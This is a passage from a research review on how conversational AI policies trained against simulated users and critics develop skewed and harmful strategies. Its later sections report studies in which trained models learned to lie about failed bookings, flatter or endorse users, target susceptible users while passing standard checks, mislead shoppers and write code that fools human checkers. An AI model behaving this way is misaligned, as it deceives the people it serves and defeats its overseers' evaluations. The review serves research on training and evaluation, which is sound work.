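The last policy has perfect scores on B and convergence and the same entropy as the humans, but it would be useless as a supporter. It picks *i* where the human used *j* as often as it picks *j* where the human used *i*, so the disagreements balance and every preference score is 1. LLaMA2-70B looks much less biased than GPT-4, but its B is indistinguishable from that of a policy that picks one of the eight strategies uniformly at random. It was also less accurate than GPT-4, even though its prompt included two examples and GPT-4's had none.

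The die gets a B above 0 because the human supporters don't use all strategies equally. It picks "others" more often than they do, which looks like a preference. In Kang and colleagues' smaller test set, where the humans used "others" even less, the same die would have a B of about 0.91. Reports of B should therefore include the value for random choice on the same data.

Training can also make a model both more accurate and more biased. Zhou, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ESConv and got a macro F1 of 22.10, compared with 12.41 for the same model with two examples in its prompt. But B was also higher after fine-tuning, at 1.79 compared with 1.19, though their own training method then lowered it. A developer who chose between the prompted and fine-tuned versions by B alone would pick the less accurate one.

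Rewarding variety does not solve the problem. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) warns that maximising entropy may produce diverse but random behaviour. In the persuasion experiment, adding descriptions of the strategies to one agent's prompt raised its entropy, but the agent performed worse than the version without them.

### Concentrated choices can be right

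If nearly everyone who contacts a service needs to answer the same questions first, a good policy will ask those questions nearly every time. Entropy would make this policy look narrow, but B would not if the human supporters also asked the same questions.

B is less helpful when a model differs from the human supporters for a good reason. It uses the supporter's choice as the standard, but ESConv's supporters were crowd workers, and several strategies may suit the same moment. If a model reassures someone where the worker made a suggestion, the disagreement counts towards B even if the person would have found reassurance more helpful. A high value shows that a model differs from these supporters in a consistent direction, but a developer needs evidence about the quality of the replies to call that difference an error.

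People can like replies that rely on a few strategies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan et al., 2026) compared replies from people and three models to Reddit posts asking for support. GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the post in every reply, gave advice in 96% and validated the poster's feelings in 90%, but asked questions in only 6%. Human replies used a wider range of tactics. Yet raters gave the models average empathy scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for people. The experiment tested only single replies, so it can't show whether people would tire of the same pattern over eight turns, or whether a question would have led to better advice.

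High ratings don't prove that the models chose well, either. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that endorsed the user's account of who or what was to blame. Lay raters noticed only 60% of the cases experts had confirmed. A policy that mostly agrees with people could therefore earn good ratings and still leave them worse off.

### When there is no human choice to compare with

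B requires a human choice at each point in the conversation, and simulated conversations don't have one. A policy might start from a real ESConv case, but after its first reply, the simulated patient's answers can depart from the original conversation, soon leading to a situation that no human supporter faced.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless report B for planners that talk to simulated users, with values up to 2.97. They say it compares the strategies the planner selected with the "contextually appropriate" ones, but don't explain who or what decided which were appropriate. It is also unclear how many strategies were on their standardised list. There must have been more than ESConv's eight, because they report an entropy of 3.26 for a prompted model in emotional support, which is impossible with eight. Without the number of strategies, the maximum possible B is unknown too. Comparing planners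 within the same task is safer than relying on the absolute values, as long as the reference was the same for each planner.

A developer could ask a language model for the appropriate strategy, but B would then measure disagreement with that model, and a policy with the same preferences would look unbiased. ExTES has a similar problem because ChatGPT generated its conversations. The developer could instead assume that every strategy is equally appropriate. B would then depend only on how often the policy uses each strategy, so it would penalise a policy for favouring a few strategies even when they are the right ones, much as entropy does.

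Replaying real transcripts avoids these problems. The policy chooses a strategy at each point where a human supporter did, and the next turn comes from the transcript regardless of the policy's choice. *Steering the Compass* (2026) also uses reference choices when it applies the measure to strategies from cognitive behavioural therapy. But replay tests the policy only in situations that human supporters created, and a policy trained in simulation may create different ones. To cover those, people would have to read a sample of the policy's own conversations and say what they would do next. Asking several people about each conversation would also show how often more than one strategy is reasonable.

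## How a policy learns its simulator's preferences

ChatGPT favored reassurance before anyone trained it to plan conversations. A dialogue policy can also acquire a preference during training with simulated users and critics, and that preference can be much stronger than the error that caused it.

In a given situation, the simulated reward for a strategy *a* is its value to real people plus an error:

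r(a) = v(a) + e(a)

The error combines the mistakes of the simulated user and the critic. An error that raises every strategy's score equally doesn't change which strategy the policy learns, and random errors tend to average out. But if a simulated patient always responds too well to reassurance, reassurance scores too high in every conversation. The policy is trained only on the sum of the real benefit and the error, so it learns whichever strategy scores higher, whether that strategy helps people or the simulation overrates it.

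A bonus of 0.1 is easy to get in PPDPP. If two of the critic's ten answers change from "feels better" to "solved", the average score rises by 0.1. Ending the conversation one turn sooner is also worth 0.1.

### From a small error to a strong preference

How much a bonus changes behaviour depends on how freely the policy can pursue reward. Many training methods charge the policy for moving away from its starting probabilities, π₀. They maximise

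expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the starting ones, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began.

This problem has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by finding the probabilities at which no small change would improve the objective, given that they must sum to 1. At that point

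log π*(a) = log π₀(a) + r(a) ÷ β + constant

and therefore

π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

Suppose reassurance and questions are equally good for people and equally likely at the start, but the simulation overrates reassurance by 0.1. With β = 0.05, reassurance becomes exp(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = e², or 7.4, times as likely as a question, so the policy reassures 88% of the time. With β = 0.02, the ratio is e⁵, or 148, and the policy reassures over 99% of the time. The table adds two variations on this example.

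| β | Equally good, 50% at the start | Equally good, 5% at the start | Questions better by 0.05, 50% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 5% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 13% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 88% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 89% | 92% |

*Share of reassurance after training, when the simulation overrates it by 0.1 (calculated)*

In the last column, questions are the better strategy. An accurate reward would give them a 92% share at β = 0.02, but with the error, reassurance gets that share instead. Weaker regularisation makes the policy choose the strategy with the higher reward more often, which helps when the reward is right and does more damage when it is wrong.

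Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution to study how training on human preferences makes models more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. They prove that the change in how often a behaviour occurs is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z

where p is how often it occurred before training, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r ÷ β) over replies with and without it. If p is 0 or 1, nothing changes. Training on a biased reward can therefore strengthen a habit that the starting policy already has a little of, but in this idealised setting it can't create one from nothing. PPDPP's policy starts by imitating human supporters, who use all eight ESConv strategies, so every strategy is available for a bias to strengthen.

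Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had another model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others. Choosing replies by score favours whatever scores well, but the researchers had sorted the questions using a different model's replies, so the bias carried over from one model to another. The experiment used single replies and reward models built on ratings, with no simulated users.

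The formula describes where ideal training would end, which no real planner reaches exactly. PPDPP's update has no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which corresponds to β = 0. Given enough training, the policy would put all its probability on the strategy with the highest simulated reward, however small the lead. In practice, training stops after 1,000 conversations. A policy can also prefer different strategies in different situations, so its choices become narrow overall only if the same strategy scores best in most of them. This is more likely when the simulator makes the same error about a strategy in every situation, such as the excessive interest Chen's simulated parents show after sales pitches.

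### Narrow policies without simulated users

A true advantage of 0.1 has the same effect in the formula as an error of 0.1, so a narrow policy does not prove that the simulator was biased. Maximising expected reward narrows a policy's choices even when the simulator is unbiased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to narrow comes from the objective itself, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

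Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, studied models trained mainly on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, a kind of training that involves no real or simulated user. They trained models from two families with five common methods, and in each case accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the loss of alternative strategies for solving problems. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together, and these groups roughly match the solution methods a person would recognise.

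They also prove that a KL penalty can't always prevent this. When the best strategy's lead over the second best is large enough relative to β, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the best one. If eight strategies start out equally likely, a lead of 0.1 gives the best one 51% of the probability at β = 0.05 and 95% at β = 0.02.

To show that a policy's preferences come from its simulated user, researchers have to change the simulated user, keep everything else the same, and see whether the policy's preferences change too.

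### Four planners, three tasks, three model families

Huang and colleagues, a different group, did this in *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (March 2026). They tested the planners PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP on price negotiation, emotional support and charity persuasion, using GPT-4.1, LLaMA-3-70B and Qwen-32B as the language models. All the planners in a task chose from the same list of strategies, and a separate critic judged whether the conversation had reached its goal and gave the reward. For comparison, they also prompted each language model to pick the most appropriate strategy without a planner.

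PPDPP with GPT-4.1 on the persuasion task had the most extreme result. Its strategy preference bias, B, was 2.92, compared with 1.02 for plain prompting, and its entropy was 0.26, compared with 2.08. An entropy of 0.26 means that a single strategy made up more than 90% of the choices, so a person talking to the system would hear much the same kind of appeal in almost every turn.

The table averages B over the three model families.

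| | Negotiation | Emotional support | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| PPDPP | 2.31 | 1.45 | 2.50 |
| TRIP, without personas | 1.63 | 1.57 | 1.86 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.91 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| DPDP | 1.84 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

*Mean B (calculated from the published scores)*

PPDPP and TRIP, which train a policy by reinforcement learning, had a higher B than plain prompting in all nine combinations of task and model family. GDP-Zero and DPDP, which use tree search, were less biased than plain prompting in emotional support and only a little more biased in persuasion. Huang and colleagues suggest that search considers a wider range of strategies at each decision, whereas a trained policy stores its preferences in its parameters. GDP-Zero also starts a new search before each reply, so an error in one conversation can't accumulate over thousands of updates.

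The negotiation results don't fit this account well, because both search-based planners had a higher average B than TRIP did without personas. This doesn't show in the paper's main comparison, which uses runs with personas for TRIP and runs without them for the other planners. The runs with personas have a higher B. Personas are a normal part of TRIP, but the comparison mixes their effect with that of the planner.

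The comparison with plain prompting also can't show how much of PPDPP's bias came from reinforcement learning. PPDPP starts from a small policy model trained by imitation, not from a prompted GPT-4.1, and Huang and colleagues don't report that model's B before reinforcement learning. If it was already 2, reinforcement learning added much less than the step from 1.02 to 2.92 suggests. Measuring the same policy's B before and after reinforcement learning would show how much the training added.

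### Swapping the user, the system and the critic

The second experiment is a stronger test of the simulator's influence. Huang and colleagues assigned the three language models to the roles of system, user and critic in all 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3). With four planners and three tasks, this made 324 runs. They then compared pairs of runs that differed only in the model filling one role, using the convergence score, where 1 means identical use of strategies.

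| Role that changed | Convergence |
|---|---|
| User, negotiation | 0.2–0.4 |
| System or critic, negotiation | 0.6–0.8 |
| User, emotional support | 0.1–0.3 |
| System, typical range | 0.5–0.7 |
| Critic | from 0.4 in persuasion to 0.8 in emotional support |

If a buyer makes a counter-offer 95% of the time with one simulated seller and asks a question 95% of the time with another, the convergence is 0.29. Changing the seller's model could therefore change the buyer's dominant strategy. The effects of changing only the system or the critic aren't small either, since their range includes 0.72, the score for the earlier swap between 80% questions and 80% reassurance.

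Huang and colleagues don't report repeat runs with the same three models, so it is unclear how similar the results would be. When several strategies score about equally well, chance can decide which one becomes dominant. But such variation would lower the scores for all three roles, so it probably doesn't explain why the scores were so much lower for the user.

Another explanation is harder to rule out, because the simulated user influences which situations arise as well as what the policy learns. A seller who rejects every offer will get more counter-offers even from an unchanged policy. The researchers could have isolated what each policy had learned by training policies with different simulated users and then testing them all with the same one, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the user model affects strategy use, but weaker evidence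 that the policies acquired different preferences from it.

Huang and colleagues' explanation of the critic's role contradicts their figures. They argue that changing the critic should matter less in persuasion, where critics largely agree on whether someone has donated, than in emotional support, where progress is subjective. But the score was 0.4 in persuasion and 0.8 in emotional support, which means that changing the critic mattered more in persuasion. Either the explanation is wrong or the two numbers were swapped. For emotional support, the finding that the user matters most holds either way, because changing the user gave scores of 0.1–0.3, lower than both numbers. For persuasion, the text gives no range for changing the user, so the critic may matter about as much.

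No people took part in the runs, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4.1, LLaMA or Qwen was the most realistic user, or which of the policies people would prefer. The results are still a problem for anyone who trains a policy with one of these models. If the policies differ as much as the scores suggest, at most one can be close to the best policy for a given group of people, unless several strategies work about equally well. The paper's gaps about reference choices and the number of strategies make its B values uncertain, but the comparison between roles doesn't use B.

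### Whether personas help

Training a policy with a varied group of simulated users, instead of just one, might teach it a more balanced preference. TRIP is based on a similar idea. Huang and colleagues tested it by giving the simulated users different personalities and decision-making styles, and compared B with and without these personas for every planner, task and model family.

B was higher with personas in all 36 comparisons. It rose by 0.28 on average, and by 0.20 or less in half of the comparisons. The largest rise was 0.97, for GDP-Zero with GPT-4.1 in emotional support, although the paper's text attributes it to PPDPP. The text also says that personas often made the bias worse, but a note to the results reports no statistically significant difference between planners with and without personas.

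The two statements are hard to reconcile because the paper doesn't name the significance test. A test that treats the two conditions as separate groups can easily miss a small rise, because B varies so much between tasks and planners. A test on the 36 matched pairs would be more sensitive. B rose in all 36, which would be extremely unlikely if personas made no difference and the comparisons were independent, but they aren't independent because they share models, tasks and probably personas. The results are clear enough to conclude that these personas did not reduce B, and they suggest a modest increase.

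Huang and colleagues think that personas make simulated users more predictable and so easier to exploit. A "logical" user might always respond to appeals to credibility, for example, and an emotional user to appeals to emotion. This may well happen, but a policy that learned to suit both would need at least two strategies, so predictability doesn't readily explain a rise in bias. The rise could also come from habits of the underlying model that all the personas share. Forty personas simulated by the same cooperative model could still all give in to the same kind of request.

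In a further experiment, the researchers let the policies use harmful strategies, such as threats, and the policies used them more as training went on. Whether the simulated users or the goal itself rewarded these strategies is a separate question.

### Errors that build up over a conversation

So far, each strategy has had a fixed bonus, but in a conversation an unrealistic reply also changes the rest of the exchange. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject the edit and ask for another, while a sycophantic simulated user accepts it with a compliment. The simulated conversation then continues from the accepted edit, so the system gets no practice at recovering from the rejection.

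They prove a limit on how much this can make a policy's total reward with real users, J_real, differ from its total reward in simulation, J_sim. Let δᵢ be the simulator's error at turn *i*. In a single situation, the error is the sum, over all possible replies, of the absolute difference between the reply's probability from a real user and from the simulated user. If a real customer asks the price 80% of the time and writes "Busy" 20% of the time, and the simulated customer does so 90% and 10% of the time, the error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The error δᵢ is the average of this sum over the situations that the policy reaches with real users.

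For a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, in which no single reward is larger than R_max in either direction,

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ (H − i) δᵢ

The proof bounds the mismatch between real and simulated histories turn by turn. The histories are the same at the start. Each turn adds at most δᵢ to the mismatch, because giving the same simulated user two sets of histories can't make the sets more different. The mismatch at any turn is therefore at most the sum of the earlier errors. An error at turn *i* counts H − i times because it can affect the reward at that turn and every later one.

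With an error of 0.2 at every turn, the limit for seven turns is (7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × 0.2 × R_max = 5.6 R_max. For 14 turns it is 21 R_max. Doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit, which is why Wang and colleagues say the mismatch compounds quadratically.

The real gap may be much smaller than this limit. The formula counts every difference in wording, so it treats "yes please" and "sure, go ahead" as being as different as "yes" and "no". Two writers rarely give the same sentences the same probabilities, so δ is close to its maximum of 2 in ordinary text. At δ = 2, the limit for seven turns is 56 times R_max, although the gap can never exceed 14 times R_max. To get a useful number, a developer would have to group replies by what they mean for the task, as in the customer example.

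The quadratic growth also depends on when the policy receives its rewards. If the only reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the same proof gives

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max × Σᵢ δᵢ

which grows in proportion to the length of the conversation. In the seven-turn example, the limit falls from 5.6 to 1.4 times R_max. Early errors can still matter a great deal, but each counts only once.

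The theorem applies to a fixed policy, but training keeps changing the policy, which changes the situations it encounters. A simulated seller may behave realistically through the one or two refusals that are common in real negotiations, then keep making concessions after a fifth refusal, when most people would have stopped replying. If these concessions increase the policy's reward, training leads it towards conversations with repeated refusals. A developer who checks the simulator only on ordinary transcripts will miss the problem.

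Training on recorded conversations avoids simulated users but has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues prove a matching limit for it, with δᵢ replaced by how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the system in the recordings. In their example, a maths tutor makes a small mistake and the student points it out. A tutor trained only on recordings of good tutoring has never had to recover from its own mistake, and may make another. The theorem limits how much two policies' results can differ but does not show which is better, so it gives no reason to prefer the old policy.

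### Training with a better-matched simulated user

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Calibrated Interactive RL. They first fine-tune a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the user's side of recorded conversations. This simulated user sees the correct answer or target document, so it can tell whether the system is making progress. They then freeze the simulator and train a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, in new conversations with it. For each task, they run 32 conversations of up to seven exchanges and compare each conversation's reward with the average of the 32.

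It also divides these differences by the spread of the 32 rewards. This enlarges small differences when the conversations all score about the same, so a small, consistent error can drive training if little else separates them. The training has no KL penalty.

The researchers tested the method on document editing and mathematics. For editing, the reward is BLEU, which measures how closely the words of the final document match a target text. For mathematics, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each result over three test runs.

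| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| On recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
| With a prompted simulated user | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| With a fine-tuned simulated user | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

The most important result is that training with the prompted simulated user made the model worse at editing, lowering its score from 32.2 without training to 26.1. Fine-tuning the simulated user prevented this, and the difference of 8.5 points between the two versions is far larger than the variation between runs. In editing, the fine-tuned user's advantage of 0.8 points over recorded conversations is well within that variation. Its advantage of 2.2 points over the prompted user in mathematics is also well within it, and amounts to about four of the 200 test problems.

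Wang and colleagues describe fine-tuning their simulator as alignment with real human behaviour. According to their appendix, however, a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in the 1,860 recorded conversations about mathematics and the 16,028 about editing. It also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. Fine-tuning therefore taught the training simulator to imitate the model used in the test, although the researchers say that their test is independent of that simulator.

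This makes the experiment poor evidence that the method helps people, but it is still useful for studying how policies depend on simulated users. Both editing policies trained on the same task with the same reward, and only the simulated user differed. The policy did much worse when the user in the test behaved differently from the one in training.

Wang and colleagues blame sycophancy, but sycophancy alone can't explain the fall. The editing reward compares the final document with a fixed target, so a compliment from the simulated user doesn't raise it, but information about the target could. The researchers also mention that prompted simulated users give away the answer too early, and this one had the target document in its instructions. A policy trained with a user that reveals the answer gains less from asking good questions, and then does badly with a user who withholds it. The researchers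 don't report how often the answer leaked, so this explanation is a guess. They do report that conversations with the resulting policy averaged 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), up from 2,470 before training.

In mathematics, training with the same kind of prompted user raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%. A model can solve most of these problems from the question alone, whatever the simulated student does. In editing, counselling and negotiation, the model has to find out what the user wants, so an unrealistic simulated user is likely to do more harm.

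## Harmful strategies: biased simulator or wrong goal

Some strategies that a policy learns to repeat are harmful, not just tedious. If a simulated seller lowers the price after a threat, training makes the policy more likely to threaten, just as it strengthens a small bias towards reassurance. The simulated seller may be biased, giving in where a person would walk away. But people may give in to threats too. In that case the simulation is accurate, and the problem is that the goal counts only the price, so making the seller more realistic would not reduce the threats.

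### Simulator error and goal error

Let r(a) be the average reward for strategy *a* in simulation, g(a) the reward it would earn with real people under the same goal, and w(a) its actual value to the people it affects, on the same scale. Then

r(a) − w(a) = [r(a) − g(a)] + [g(a) − w(a)]

The first bracket is simulator error and the second is goal error. The earlier formula, r(a) = v(a) + e(a), left out goal error because it assumed g and w were the same.

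Suppose threats raise the sale-to-list ratio by 0.3 in simulation. If real sellers stop replying and the ratio doesn't rise, the whole 0.3 is simulator error. If the ratio also rises by 0.3 with real sellers, there is no simulator error, and any harm the threats do is goal error. If it rises by 0.1, both errors may be present.

Distinguishing a biased simulator from a wrong goal requires two measurements with real people. The first compares their results under the original goal, with and without the strategy. If the strategy's advantage disappears, the simulator was wrong. If it remains, the second measurement has to cover something the goal leaves out, such as whether donors regret their gift a week later. Choosing that measure requires a judgement about what counts as harm. A low price alone doesn't show harm, since any price cut that helps the buyer costs the seller money.

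### Threats and shaming over ten epochs

Huang and colleagues, who compared the four planners, also tested what happens when harmful strategies are available. They added these to the ordinary lists:

- in price negotiation, threats, aggressive demands and subjective criticism;
- in emotional support, minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting the person and directing them;
- in charity persuasion, excessive requests, coercion, shaming and deception.

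They trained two planners for ten epochs (rounds of training), with GPT-4.1 as the simulator. The planners chose the harmful strategies more and more often in all three tasks, and simulated success often rose at the same time.

Training usually raises success whatever strategies are on the list, so the parallel rise doesn't prove that the harmful strategies caused the success. Huang and colleagues also report that planners relying heavily on threats succeeded more often than those using mostly appropriate strategies. That comparison is better evidence, but a clearer test would have been to train the same planners for ten epochs without the added strategies.

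In their example, a buyer offers $380 for a sofa and loveseat, and the simulated seller comes down to $550. The table shows the rest of the negotiation.

| Buyer's move | Strategy label | Seller's reply | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the set bulky and dated | Subjective criticism | $520 | $30 |
| Warns that the seller may have to pay movers | Threat | $500 | $20 |
| Cites similar sales at about $430 | Information | $480 | $20 |
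| Demands $420 as the final price | Aggressive demand | $450 | $30 |
| Says $420 is already a stretch | Counter without a price | $430 | $20 |
| Insists on $420 now or no deal | Threat | $420 | $10 |

The four harmful moves won an average of $22.50 each and the two ordinary ones $20, so this conversation gives little reason to think that threats worked better than information. It mainly shows a seller who concedes after every message. The labels are also broad, since many human buyers would say "$420 or no deal" without thinking of it as a threat.

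Huang and colleagues think the seller is weak because the model playing it is too compliant, which would be simulator error. For the other two tasks, they mostly describe goal error. In emotional support, telling people what to do may bring quick relief, which counts as success, without helping them cope later. Shaming people may get a donation today but put them off giving again. If these explanations are right, real people would reward these strategies too, and removing the simulator's bias would not stop the policy from using them.

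The researchers argue that these strategies would be less effective in the real world, but they did not test this with people.

### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Two years earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had shown that a policy can learn harmful behaviour without having it on a list. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In four settings, the model learned to

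- claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the customer out of the trip;
- encourage users who wanted approval for drug use, theft or violence;
- play down the risks of a harmful act that the user was considering;
- agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

The booking assistant is almost purely a case of goal error. A real customer couldn't see that the booking had failed either, so they would probably also be satisfied until the day of the flight.

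Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users in their therapy-like setting to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model learns from such users, not how common they are. The researchers accept that this feedback doesn't represent most people, but argue that a small minority is enough to teach a model to cause harm. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which in the main experiment suggested that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

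A policy can learn a different response for each situation it can recognise, so training on the other 98% of users does not stop it from learning harmful behaviour toward the 2% who are susceptible. This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed, and for the model trained with 2% susceptible users they did not change at all. When Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to steer customers away from booking.

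Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the policy can't tell which users want approval. They used RLVER, a training method for empathetic dialogue in which the simulated user's emotional reaction is the reward. In RLVER's standard set of 500 user profiles, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They varied that share, trained Qwen2.5-7B on each version, and tested the resulting models on 1,000 Reddit posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

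Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. After training without any approval-seeking users, the figure was 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the rise, which was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who didn't.

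The model had not become worse at recognising fault. Zhang and colleagues measured this with d′, a standard statistic for how well a judge separates two groups:

d′ = z(share of not-at-fault posters endorsed) − z(share of at-fault posters endorsed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The untrained model endorsed 61% and 34% of the two groups, so d′ was about 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69. If the shares rose to 75% and 49%, d′ would barely change, to about 0.70. The model would separate the groups as well as before but endorse more people in both, which is roughly what happened in training.

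When users' goals were stated during training, the policy targeted users who sought approval, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of posters with that goal, whether or not they were at fault. So hiding users' goals makes the harm smaller but spreads it over all users.

The experiment also shows how a biased simulator and a wrong goal can combine. If only 5% of real users want this kind of approval, a simulation with a share of 24.6% exaggerates the effect. At the measured rate, correcting the share would reduce the rise in endorsement from about 8–11 percentage points to about 2. The remaining 2 points would come from the wrong goal, because the reward would still favor pleasing the real users who want approval. The real share is unknown, and nobody has tested whether training with real users shifts endorsement in the same way.

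### Follow-ups with human participants

The clearest human evidence of goal error comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Its chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the specifications. In training, a simulated shopper decides what to buy and then picks the better of two conversations. It does this immediately in one version of the training, and in the other only after it is told whether the product met the requirement. The same language model makes the judgement in both versions.

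A chatbot can make a shopper's immediate judgement more favourable by making false claims, because that judgement depends on what the shopper believes. A judgement made after the purchase depends on what the product is actually like, which the chatbot can't change. In simulation, training on immediate judgements steadily raised satisfaction while shoppers ended up worse off.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other, using replies generated in advance.

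| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been enough scores 0.8.

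People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome. Their immediate ratings did not reflect a large difference in how well the chatbots served them, which is goal error. Training on these ratings would have done little to discourage deception, but the study doesn't show that it would have taught deception, because people didn't rate the misleading chatbot clearly higher. The simulated shopper preferred the misleading chatbot more strongly than people did, which may be partly simulator error. The purchases were imaginary, and people might check claims more carefully when spending their own money.

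El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The trained models usually did better with these audiences, but they also usually produced more misleading or inflammatory text. El and Zou also showed people product descriptions from one trained model beside those from its untrained version. People preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation.

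This is weak evidence that people reward deception, because the same model misrepresented products in only 2.60% of its descriptions, up from 2.28% before training. Even if every such description had won instead of half of them, that would add only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which was 6.2 points above an even split. People must have liked mostly something else about the descriptions.

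El and Zou also repeated the training with audiences described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average, but election disinformation, which had increased by an average of 25% with the first audience, did not. The goal was the same both times, so some of the harm depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge, but they did not test this.

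People don't necessarily respond more to a system that uses more manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' views on public policy, finance or health, sometimes with instructions to use manipulative tactics and otherwise with only a hidden goal. A control group read one-sided information cards. The researchers measured changes in belief and whether participants would commit money.

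The model could change both, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. The results also differed between subjects and countries. They are a reason not to assume that the threats and shaming in Huang and colleagues' study would either work or fail on people, although these conversations did not involve haggling or counselling.

### Replacing the simulator with people

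Using feedback from real users would remove errors caused by the simulator, but not those caused by choosing the wrong goal. People in *PRISM-X* rewarded sycophancy about as much as GPT-4o did, and Shapira and colleagues explain how training strengthens sycophancy by starting from human comparisons of replies. If the goal is approval, real users may teach a policy to flatter them even without a simulator.

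Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a similar problem with tasks that have right answers. For programming, they watched people check code and saw that most checks used two or three simple tests, so they rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. This rule imitated a human evaluator well. Its results correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgments.

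After training, the share of the model's programs approved by people with ten minutes to check each one rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct hardly changed. These evaluators accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. The model had learned to write less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Imitating the evaluators more accurately would not have helped much, because they missed these errors themselves.

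The result was similar when the reward came from a model trained on human votes in Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to decide whether the model's answer to a question about a long passage was right. People accepted 46.7% of its wrong answers before it was trained with this reward and 70.2% afterwards. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. With more time, evaluators might have caught more of the errors, but users who tap a thumbs-up button probably spend even less time checking.

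According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), a 2025 project, RLUF, used live traffic from a working product to train a model that predicts users' positive reactions. Optimising for those predictions increased positive reactions from real users, but it also created pressure towards reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Even though the reactions came from people, the developers had to balance the new reward against helpfulness and safety.

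## Whether policies trained on simulated users help real people

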